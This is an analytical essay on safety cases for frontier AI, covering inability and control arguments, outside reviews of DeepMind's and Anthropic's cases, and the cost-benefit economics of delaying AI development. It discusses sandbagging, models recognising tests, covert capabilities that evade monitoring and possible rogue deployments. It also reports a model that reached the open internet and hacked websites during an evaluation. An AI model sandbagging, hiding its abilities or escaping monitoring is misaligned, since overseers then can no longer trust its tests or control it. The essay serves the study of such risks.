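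Safety cases come from industries where a single accident can kill many people. Regulators used to check mainly that companies followed fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules didn't encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the offshore, aerospace and defence industries later adopted them. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard diagram format. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, but most practitioners consider them effective.

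### How the argument is built

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their example, the system is an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that it causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, which include a forecast. The developer allows for one year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once the actual gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

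The argument starts from a top claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and works down to claims specific enough for evidence to support. In a common format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, the author can split a claim into parts or replace it with something easier to test. For example, "the model is bad at finding flaws in real software" might become "the model fails a particular set of test tasks". This substitution needs a side-claim that the tasks resemble the real work. Authors also record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might fail.

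Suppose a model might help someone break into a bank. The developer could argue that the model cannot help, even with every safeguard removed. If it can, the developer could argue that safeguards such as classifiers and monitoring will prevent the harm (a control argument), or that the model will consistently behave well although it could do otherwise (a trustworthiness argument).

Developers have mostly relied on inability arguments, which are the simplest to make but fail once models become capable enough. A control argument depends on safeguards staying in place and on users not finding ways around them. A trustworthiness argument depends on the model behaving as well in untested situations as it did in the tests.

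### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) gave a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their top claim has no number, unlike the one in the example with 1,000 deaths. They thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate numerical risk limits for frontier AI, and that using one would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed.

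The template separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For the familiar kinds, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps someone with some technical background but no security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security specialist could. The developer has to test the model on at least the easiest scenarios, assuming that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

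For each scenario, the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as the hacking exercises in Cybench, and measures how well people at different skill levels do on them. If the model can't raise a non-expert's score to an apprentice's level, the developer concludes that it can't give a non-expert that much help in a real attack. This conclusion also depends on the testers bringing out the model's full ability, so they have to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort yields little.

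The developer can't list new kinds of attack in advance, so it promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary.

Most of the argument's weak points are forecasts:

| Premise | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The testers drew out nearly all the model's ability | Outsiders find better methods and keep them secret |
| Later tools and fine-tuning will not add much | Somebody invents a new technique |
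| Attackers' resources stay within bounds | A state fine-tunes the model on its private collection of software flaws |
| The company can stop new kinds of attack in time | Harm spreads too fast, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product |
| The case holds until its stated date | AI or the attackers' methods change faster than expected |

The premise about the testers is partly a statement about the past and partly a forecast that nobody else will do much better. Small errors in several premises can add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it solves 50% of the test tasks, and the testers measure 20%. If better prompting would have doubled its odds of success, its true score is 33%. If a year of improved tools doubles the odds again, the score reaches 50%. Either error alone would have left the model below the dangerous level. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues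 recommend setting the level conservatively, which amounts to a safety margin.

How much effort testers need to make depends on the attackers they have in mind. A modest effort may be enough for a scenario with unskilled criminals, but testers need the best methods available for one with skilled criminals. Even then, they can't reproduce a result that depends on data only a government has.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, filled in the part about new kinds of attack with invented figures. In their example, the company can detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days, and no new kind of attack in the past did more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. The example's conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack won't either. This forecast is based on attacks that people carried out without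 such a model, and faster or more widespread attacks could do more damage. The seven-day figure also depends on each step following the last without delay.

Goemans and colleagues note that a safety case for a model whose weights anyone can download needs more foresight, because the emergency plan does not work for such a model.

### How much confidence the premises allow

Barrett and colleagues assessed the template with Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The author first builds a positive case in which each step follows logically or rests on strong evidence. Challengers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and the author tries to answer them. Finally, the decision-maker judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The aim is a justification thorough enough that no credible doubt could still change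 the decision.

A defeater can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence for it, or show that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, a company might claim that it can shut the model down within seven days. A record of slower shutdowns would contradict this. If the company's evidence is a practice drill, a reviewer might find that nobody documented the drill properly. Even a well-documented drill would prove little if staff wouldn't follow the plan under commercial pressure.

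Assurance 2.0 also asks how much the evidence adds to what people already believed. One measure is

weight of evidence = P(claim, given the evidence) − P(claim beforehand)

Suppose a harmless model always passes a test and a dangerous one passes it 10% of the time. A reviewer who thought a model 90% likely to be harmless would raise that to 98.9% after a pass. Another reviewer who began at 50% would end at 90.9%. The first reviewer's final figure is higher, but most of it comes from that reviewer's starting opinion. A second test of the same kind would add less than the first, because a dangerous model that passed the first would probably pass the second.

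Confidence in a whole argument can be much lower than confidence in each of its premises. If an argument needs five independent premises and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Barrett and colleagues did the calculation in reverse for a small, seven-part piece of the template and found that 95% confidence in the piece requires about 99.3% confidence in every part. They expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

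Confidence of 77% in a safety argument is also far too low to support a yearly risk limit like 1 in 10 million. Suppose the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument were wrong. A 23% chance of that contributes 0.23 / 10,000, or about 1 in 43,000, which is 230 times the limit. In this case, the chance that the argument is wrong adds much more risk than the argument calculates.

Premises are seldom independent in practice. An unexpected leap in AI research could bring better tools, strengthen attackers and shorten the time the safety case stays valid, all at once. A model that hid its abilities would distort every test. When an argument needs all its premises, shared causes like these raise the chance that all of them hold, because the failures overlap. If five premises each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true ranges from 75%, if no two can fail at once, to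 95%, if they can only fail together.

When a developer relies on one argument to back up another, a shared cause of error weakens the backup because it can make both arguments wrong at once. In the same way, the failure of a shared power supply can stop both of a reactor's pumps. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if they are independent, but about 5% if half of each argument's risk comes from the same cause.

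Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods, and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the probabilities only for comparison, such as finding the weakest part of an argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make an argument look more rigorous than it is. It proposes a standard record for each doubt, with the reasons for raising or dismissing it.

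### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm under normal supervision only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. It then used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both abilities.

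Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case with the Assurance 2.0 framework. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit case, but they couldn't tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model. The case did not define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a research team or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

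The reviewers also looked for cases in which somebody had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls. A model with permission to make such changes might not need stealth to cause severe harm.

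The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. If a model sandbagged on both sets of tests, both halves of the argument would fail, so the two halves are not independent.

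The reviewers were also concerned about how long the safety case would remain valid. Google assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, the models developed before the next regular test would stay below the dangerous level. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so Google was working to improve abilities that the safety case relied on its models lacking. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would make it invalid.

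A later reworking of the case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), relies mainly on controls and other safeguards, so many doubts that would defeat a pure inability argument matter less. It suggests there is a strong argument for removing the inability branch altogether.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the longest series of such arguments, which it calls risk reports. The first, a trial run published in October 2025, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. As METR (2025) notes in its review, the report applied the same conclusion to future models within a stated scope, so it was a forecast as well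 as an assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered all the company's models but focused on Claude Opus 4.6. The company rated the risk as very low, or very low but not negligible, in three areas: sabotage by the model, automated research, and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk of help with new kinds of such weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty".

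The argument about sabotage combined several claims. Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to give a model persistent dangerous goals, since earlier models had been widely used without showing any sign of them. Anthropic's tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. The model also had trouble carrying out complex long-term plans without revealing its reasoning, so monitoring should catch most serious attempts at sabotage.

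Anthropic wrote that none of these claims was enough by itself. It also said the argument from earlier models works only if the new model was trained similarly and is not dramatically more capable. That condition is a forecast about how much a change in scale can alter a model's behaviour.

METR reviewed two parts of the February assessment. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence on automated research inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since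 the model's release.

In both reviews, METR drew reassurance from what happened after the company released the model. Someone deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence. Getting it late was acceptable for a model that turned out to be fairly safe, but it would not be for one that was dangerous from the first day.

In June Anthropic (2026) still rated the alignment risk from its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its overall rating for misalignment to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, and an inability argument can't rely on such tests for long.

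The August report also revealed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Testing how well the filters work would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was assuming they were switched on.

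For misalignment, Anthropic now breaks the risk down in a similar way to SaferAI's models of cybercrime. For each type of misalignment,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

Anthropic fills in the terms with words such as "low" rather than numbers. Its most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act or plan without leaving signs that the company's monitoring would catch. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. The claims therefore back one another up much less than they would if they were independent.

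In his review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts Anthropic would notice if it weren't. He points out that a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one of the company's evaluations, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI.

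METR has also made its own assessment, which doesn't start from a company's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it had access to non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. These findings are compatible with a low risk of catastrophe today, but they suggest that a reassuring conclusion from the spring of 2026 should have been treated as valid for only a short time.

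### When a model recognises the test

All these arguments use test results to predict how a model will behave in deployment. If a model behaves better because it can tell it is being tested, the results show only how it behaves in tests. If a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, an inability argument loses its main evidence.

A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the test. In the earlier example, dangerous models passed 10% of the time, and a pass reduced the reviewer's doubt from 10% to 1.1%. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass half the time, a pass reduces the doubt only to 5.3%. If they always pass, the doubt stays at 10%. The problem would be hard to detect from the overall pass rate, because most models in the example are harmless and pass anyway.

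Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about whether it was in training or a test roughly as often as Opus 4.5 had. This had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on how willingly it cooperated with harmful requests. The company believed it could still detect important problems because it also examined the model's internal activity and its behaviour in trial use. METR disagreed mainly on this point, as it had found minor misaligned behaviour that the company's alignment tests had missed and suspected there was more.

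Anthropic reports that models behaved in mildly worrying ways in a test where they ran a simulated business. The test was not designed to measure alignment, and the company's alignment tests would not have led it to expect this behaviour. In another test, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed when told to do so. A model would need this skill to hide something, so improvement in it weakens later safety cases even if the models' other test results stay the same. Neither result shows that the model was hiding anything.

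Zvi adds that the average effect of test awareness can mislead. It might barely change the behaviour of a well-behaved model but greatly change that of a dangerous one, which may be concealing harmful behaviour. Measurements on models that are probably harmless therefore can't establish how much test awareness matters for the dangerous models a reviewer is worried about.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that models could sandbag. Their main check was fine-tuning on examples of the task, since training a model to succeed should make it hard for the model to keep failing. This can miss an ability if the examples are poor, or if the model would solve the task in a way the testers hadn't thought of. They also proposed watching for sudden jumps in ability between models of different sizes. That check depends on another forecast, that abilities normally grow smoothly.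 Tests based on real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests, as OpenAI's simulated deployments showed, but they are difficult to build for long tasks.

### Criticisms and replies

A common objection is that whoever writes a safety case starts from the conclusion. A company that wants to release a model looks for reasons it is safe, and may not look as hard for reasons it isn't. Safety engineers call the worst result "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead.

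The usual response to doubts about a safety case is outside review. The team that examined Google's case set out to show that the system was not safe. Its members wrote down their own views of the dangers before discussing them, then built three counter-cases against the main claims. METR's reviews also show that an explicit argument lets reviewers accept a conclusion while rejecting and correcting the reasoning for it.

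Review of safety cases is slow and incomplete. One round of review on Google's case took about four months of work in total, and the reviewers had only limited contact with the company. When Anthropic published its August report, its oversight trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers begin the case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. In most published work on AI, researchers instead assess whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they didn't crash in tests. They want developers to record the hazards they identify, what they do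 about each one at every stage, and who accepts the remaining risk.

Including evidence from development would improve many AI safety cases, particularly where an early decision, such as filtering the training data, can make a large difference. The cases would also depend less on tests that the model may recognise as tests. But an aircraft designer can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, while an AI developer often can't predict how a change in training will affect the model. Evidence from development is therefore weaker for AI than for aircraft.

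In its February report, Anthropic claims that training did not encourage models to seek power. To support this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each of its reinforcement-learning tasks from 0 to 100 for the danger of encouraging power-seeking. None of the rated tasks scored above 18, but the rating failed to run on a small minority of tasks. The ratings are evidence about the training process rather than the finished model. They also depend on one model's judgement of the tasks used to train its successor, and Anthropic acknowledges that it knows of no precise definition of what it was trying to measure.

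Another complaint is that authors list doubts without saying how serious they are. Google DeepMind named several ways its own argument might fail and still expected it to hold in the near future, but did not estimate those risks or explain why they were acceptable. Such a list is still useful because outsiders can challenge the items on it. Adding an unreliable probability to each doubt might not improve it. The developer could at least rank the doubts by how much each would weaken the conclusion, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose for deciding which to investigate first.

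The passage of time is easier to deal with. Engineers treat a safety case as a document to revise, and Goemans and colleagues include a revision plan in their template. Software could automate some of this work. If the author attaches a measurable limit to each forecast, a program can check new data against the limit and, when it is crossed, flag every claim that depends on the forecast. For example, if the author allowed for new tools doubling the odds of success, the program could rerun the tests with each major new tool and raise an alarm when the odds have risen by 50%.

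Such a system would have helped detect a filter that nobody had switched on, but only if someone had listed "the filter is running" as a premise and connected it to the company's records. It can't detect a failure that the safety case's author never considered, and a person still has to decide what to do when it raises an alert. If the weights are already public by then, revising the safety case won't change who has the model.

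## Weighing forecast risks against benefits

A developer can write a good safety case without considering what people would lose if it delayed the model or released it to fewer users. Under a risk threshold, an option is either acceptable or not, whatever its benefits. In a cost-benefit analysis, someone puts the lost benefits on the same scale as the possible harm, multiplies the gains and losses from each option by their probabilities, and picks the option with the best total.

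Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 trillion, and a developer compares what it could do with a new model over the next two years:

| Option | Benefits | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $2 trillion | 0.5% | $2.5 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| Release in six months | $1.5 trillion | 0.3% | $1.5 trillion | 0 |
| Release now to vetted users only | $1.2 trillion | 0.1% | $0.5 trillion | +$0.7 trillion |
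| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.4% would rule out immediate release but give the developer no way to choose among the other three options. A threshold of 0.05% would rule out every option except never releasing, even though restricted release is worth $0.7 trillion more. The developer can make the same comparison before training, when it can still decide not to build the model.

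### When a delay pays

A delay is worth its cost if

cut in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > benefits forgone

Suppose the model would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, so that a six-month delay costs $0.5 trillion. The delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of a $500 trillion loss by 0.5 / 500, or 0.1 percentage points. A delay that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth twice what it costs, and one that lowers it from 1% to 0.95% is worth half. The value of the delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% and waiting wouldn't reduce it, a six-month delay isn't justified, though the risk may be a reason never to build the model.

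The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to the catastrophe. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so $500 trillion corresponds to 50 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, which would be a loss of $8,000 trillion at the same value per life. The delay would then break even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 16,000.

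### Growth against survival

The benefits forgone depend largely on how much AI will speed up economic growth. Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%. In that scenario, their median forecast was for annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025 (Marginal Revolution, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026). They also expected about 10 million fewer jobs in that scenario, with the richest tenth of Americans holding 80% of the wealth, the highest share since 1939. An analysis that counts only total income leaves out both effects.

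Even this modest increase makes a delay more expensive than in the first example. If AI adds 1.1 percentage points to yearly growth and the increase starts half a year late, the economy stays about 0.55% smaller than it would have been, unless it catches up later. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that is $165 billion a year, or about $4 trillion over 25 years. This raises the break-even cut from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points.

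Better forecasts of AI's abilities would do little to reduce uncertainty about the size of these benefits. Only 5.2% of the variation in the economic forecasts came from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Most of the rest came from disagreement about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied the trade-off between growth and extinction in a 2024 paper. As Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In a simple version of this problem, the planner should keep the AI running as long as

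g > δ × v

where g is the growth that AI adds each year, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Suppose g is 10%, δ is 1% and v starts at 6. The planner should continue at first, because 10% is more than 6%. But v rises as people get richer, since an extra dollar then matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once v reaches 10, it is time to stop.

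When that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, v reaches 10 after 40 years, when incomes have grown 55-fold and the planner has accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, with the same growth and yearly risk, the planner should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. With the economists' 1.1 points of extra growth instead of 10, the planner shouldn't start unless the yearly risk is below about 0.18%.

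Bostrom adds that, in Jones's model, the risk worth accepting rises greatly if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. This is because extra income is worth less as people get richer, but they still gain a great deal from not dying of cancer.

### How much to spend on safety

Spending can also reduce the risk without delaying AI development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

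Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much of the risk the spending removes. In Jones's full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

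The pandemic and the value of a life give quite different answers. At the pandemic's rate of spending, a 1% risk would justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, while the value of a life would justify more than 100%. Multiplying the risk by $10 million also stops making sense when the risk is large. A 10% risk would justify spending $1 million per person, which most people don't have. A full model avoids this problem by accounting for what people would have to give up.

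Jones's results change with the assumptions, but not enough to make the spending trivial. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* puts the best level of spending in one main scenario at about four times America's defence budget. The best level is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is half as large, and 5.9% if the spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half. It rises to 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. The effect of the spending is the least certain of these inputs, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that it was impossible to give the exact right number.

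Counting future generations increases the amount worth spending to prevent catastrophes, but the case for spending more does not depend on them. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more. They object that an argument based on future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose.

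### Lives lost by waiting

Bostrom, a philosopher, uses lives instead of dollars to measure the harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares launching it to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation is also in danger.

In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

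(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33.3%, so the first result depends heavily on how much medicine would improve.

This compares launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, it may be better to wait. Leaving out some small terms, another year's wait is worthwhile in Bostrom's model if

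fall in the risk over the year > chance of dying that year × chance that the launch would succeed

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which is 2 percentage points in the first year. People in the model have 40 years left on average, so their yearly chance of dying is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Multiplying this by the 80% chance of a safe launch gives the expected loss from waiting a year, which is also 2 points. The gain and loss nearly balance, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk is 50% but falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting a year gains 0.5 points and loses 1.25, so it is better to launch at once.

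*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has tables of the best delay under different assumptions. These are the results for the same two cases:

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 50% risk, falling by a hundredth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | No delay |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| Also, life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | No delay |
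| Also, each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

In the second row, discounting favours waiting because most of the extra 1,400 years are far in the future and count for little, while the loss from dying soon counts almost fully. If the launch would also make life much better, discounting gives people a reason to want that improvement early.

The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year also makes its delays too short. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, waiting a year in the first case would lose about 0.6 points and gain 2, so the best delay would be much longer than eight months.

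The choice of whose lives to count makes an even larger difference. Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If future generations count as well, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, rather than ordinary deaths, which humanity survives. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the best delay in the first case is about 29 years. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be right on this view.

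Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that counting only existing people was not necessarily the correct view, nor one to endorse all things considered. One defence in the same discussion was that governments usually count even fewer people, because they care relatively little about foreigners. But the people who will make the decision may weigh the risk selfishly. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

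### What one developer adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. If a developer's rivals already offer a similar model, this risk is small, because criminals can use the rivals' model instead.

Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. The first release leads to $900 million of damage and each later one adds $25 million, for a total of $1 billion. Each release brings $50 million of benefits. If four companies have already released their models, the fifth release adds more benefit than damage, so it looks justified. But the five releases together do $1 billion of damage for $250 million of benefits, so it would have been better if none of the companies had released its model.

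The common objection to marginal risk is that every company can argue that its own model adds little risk to what rivals' models already pose. If four companies have already released similar models, the fifth is correct to argue this. A company that only expects its rivals to release has a much weaker case, since its own restraint might change what they do. OpenAI's policy avoids part of this problem by relaxing its requirements only after a rival has released a high-risk model, but the company that goes first can't use the argument at all.

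Competition over the pace of development has the same structure, as Axios describes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

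In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley put numbers on Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Suppose a careful company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping is then the worse choice if rivals continue. But if stopping might persuade them to slow down too, and that would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of persuading them is above 57%.

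The 80% and 60% figures come from the company's side, and every competitor may believe it is the careful one. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races to set a good example also makes its rivals race, and that it could set the example from second place.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest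 AI model over safety concerns*.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of the decision. The median estimate was that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing the rest of its research in the meantime.

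If AI brings benefits of $1 trillion a year, delaying them by two or three days costs about $7 billion. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $500 trillion loss by about 1 in 70,000. Delaying all the benefits by six weeks would cost $115 billion, and the break-even reduction would be about 1 in 4,300. Both reductions are small, so the delay is easy to justify if the company uses the time well. Most of its value would come from better security and alignment, which the two-to-three-day figure doesn't measure. Protecting a model's weights from theft would make it safer even if it were released on the original date.

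Anthropic could lose customers to a competitor. Society would lose much less, because those customers would still have a good model to use. If the competitor were less careful, the risk to society would also fall by less than Anthropic would estimate from its own figures.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone will decide when the security work is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the documents for its stock market listing. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a major index was adding the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

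Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

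Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would provide that much time. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The break-even rule can't settle this dispute, because the two disagree about how much safer each extra month would make the world and about whether China would slow down too.

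### When the estimates differ a hundredfold

Critics can fairly object that estimates this uncertain can justify any choice. In the debate that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised, the concerned group's final median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If a six-month delay removed a twentieth of the risk, and a catastrophe meant a loss of $500 trillion, the delay would be worth $5 trillion on the concerned group's estimate and $30 billion on the sceptics'. If the delay cost $500 billion, it would be well worth the money on the first estimate but not on the second, so an analyst who already wants a particular answer can choose the estimate that gives it.

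The exercise is more useful if the analyst works backwards from the decision. To break even, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is one part in 200 of the risk as the concerned group sees it, which almost any useful work during the six months would achieve, but five-sixths of the risk as the sceptics see it, which is implausible. The two groups therefore don't need to agree on how much safety research achieves in six months, because whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the level of risk. For a measure that costs $5 billion, even the level of risk hardly matters. The measure would break even by removing less than 1% of the sceptics' risk, so both groups should support it if it has any appreciable effect.

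This only helps if the analyst reports the whole range and states which results change within it. It also can't settle disagreements about values, such as whether future generations should count, and neither can better data. In Bostrom's example, that choice changed the best delay from eight months to 29 years.

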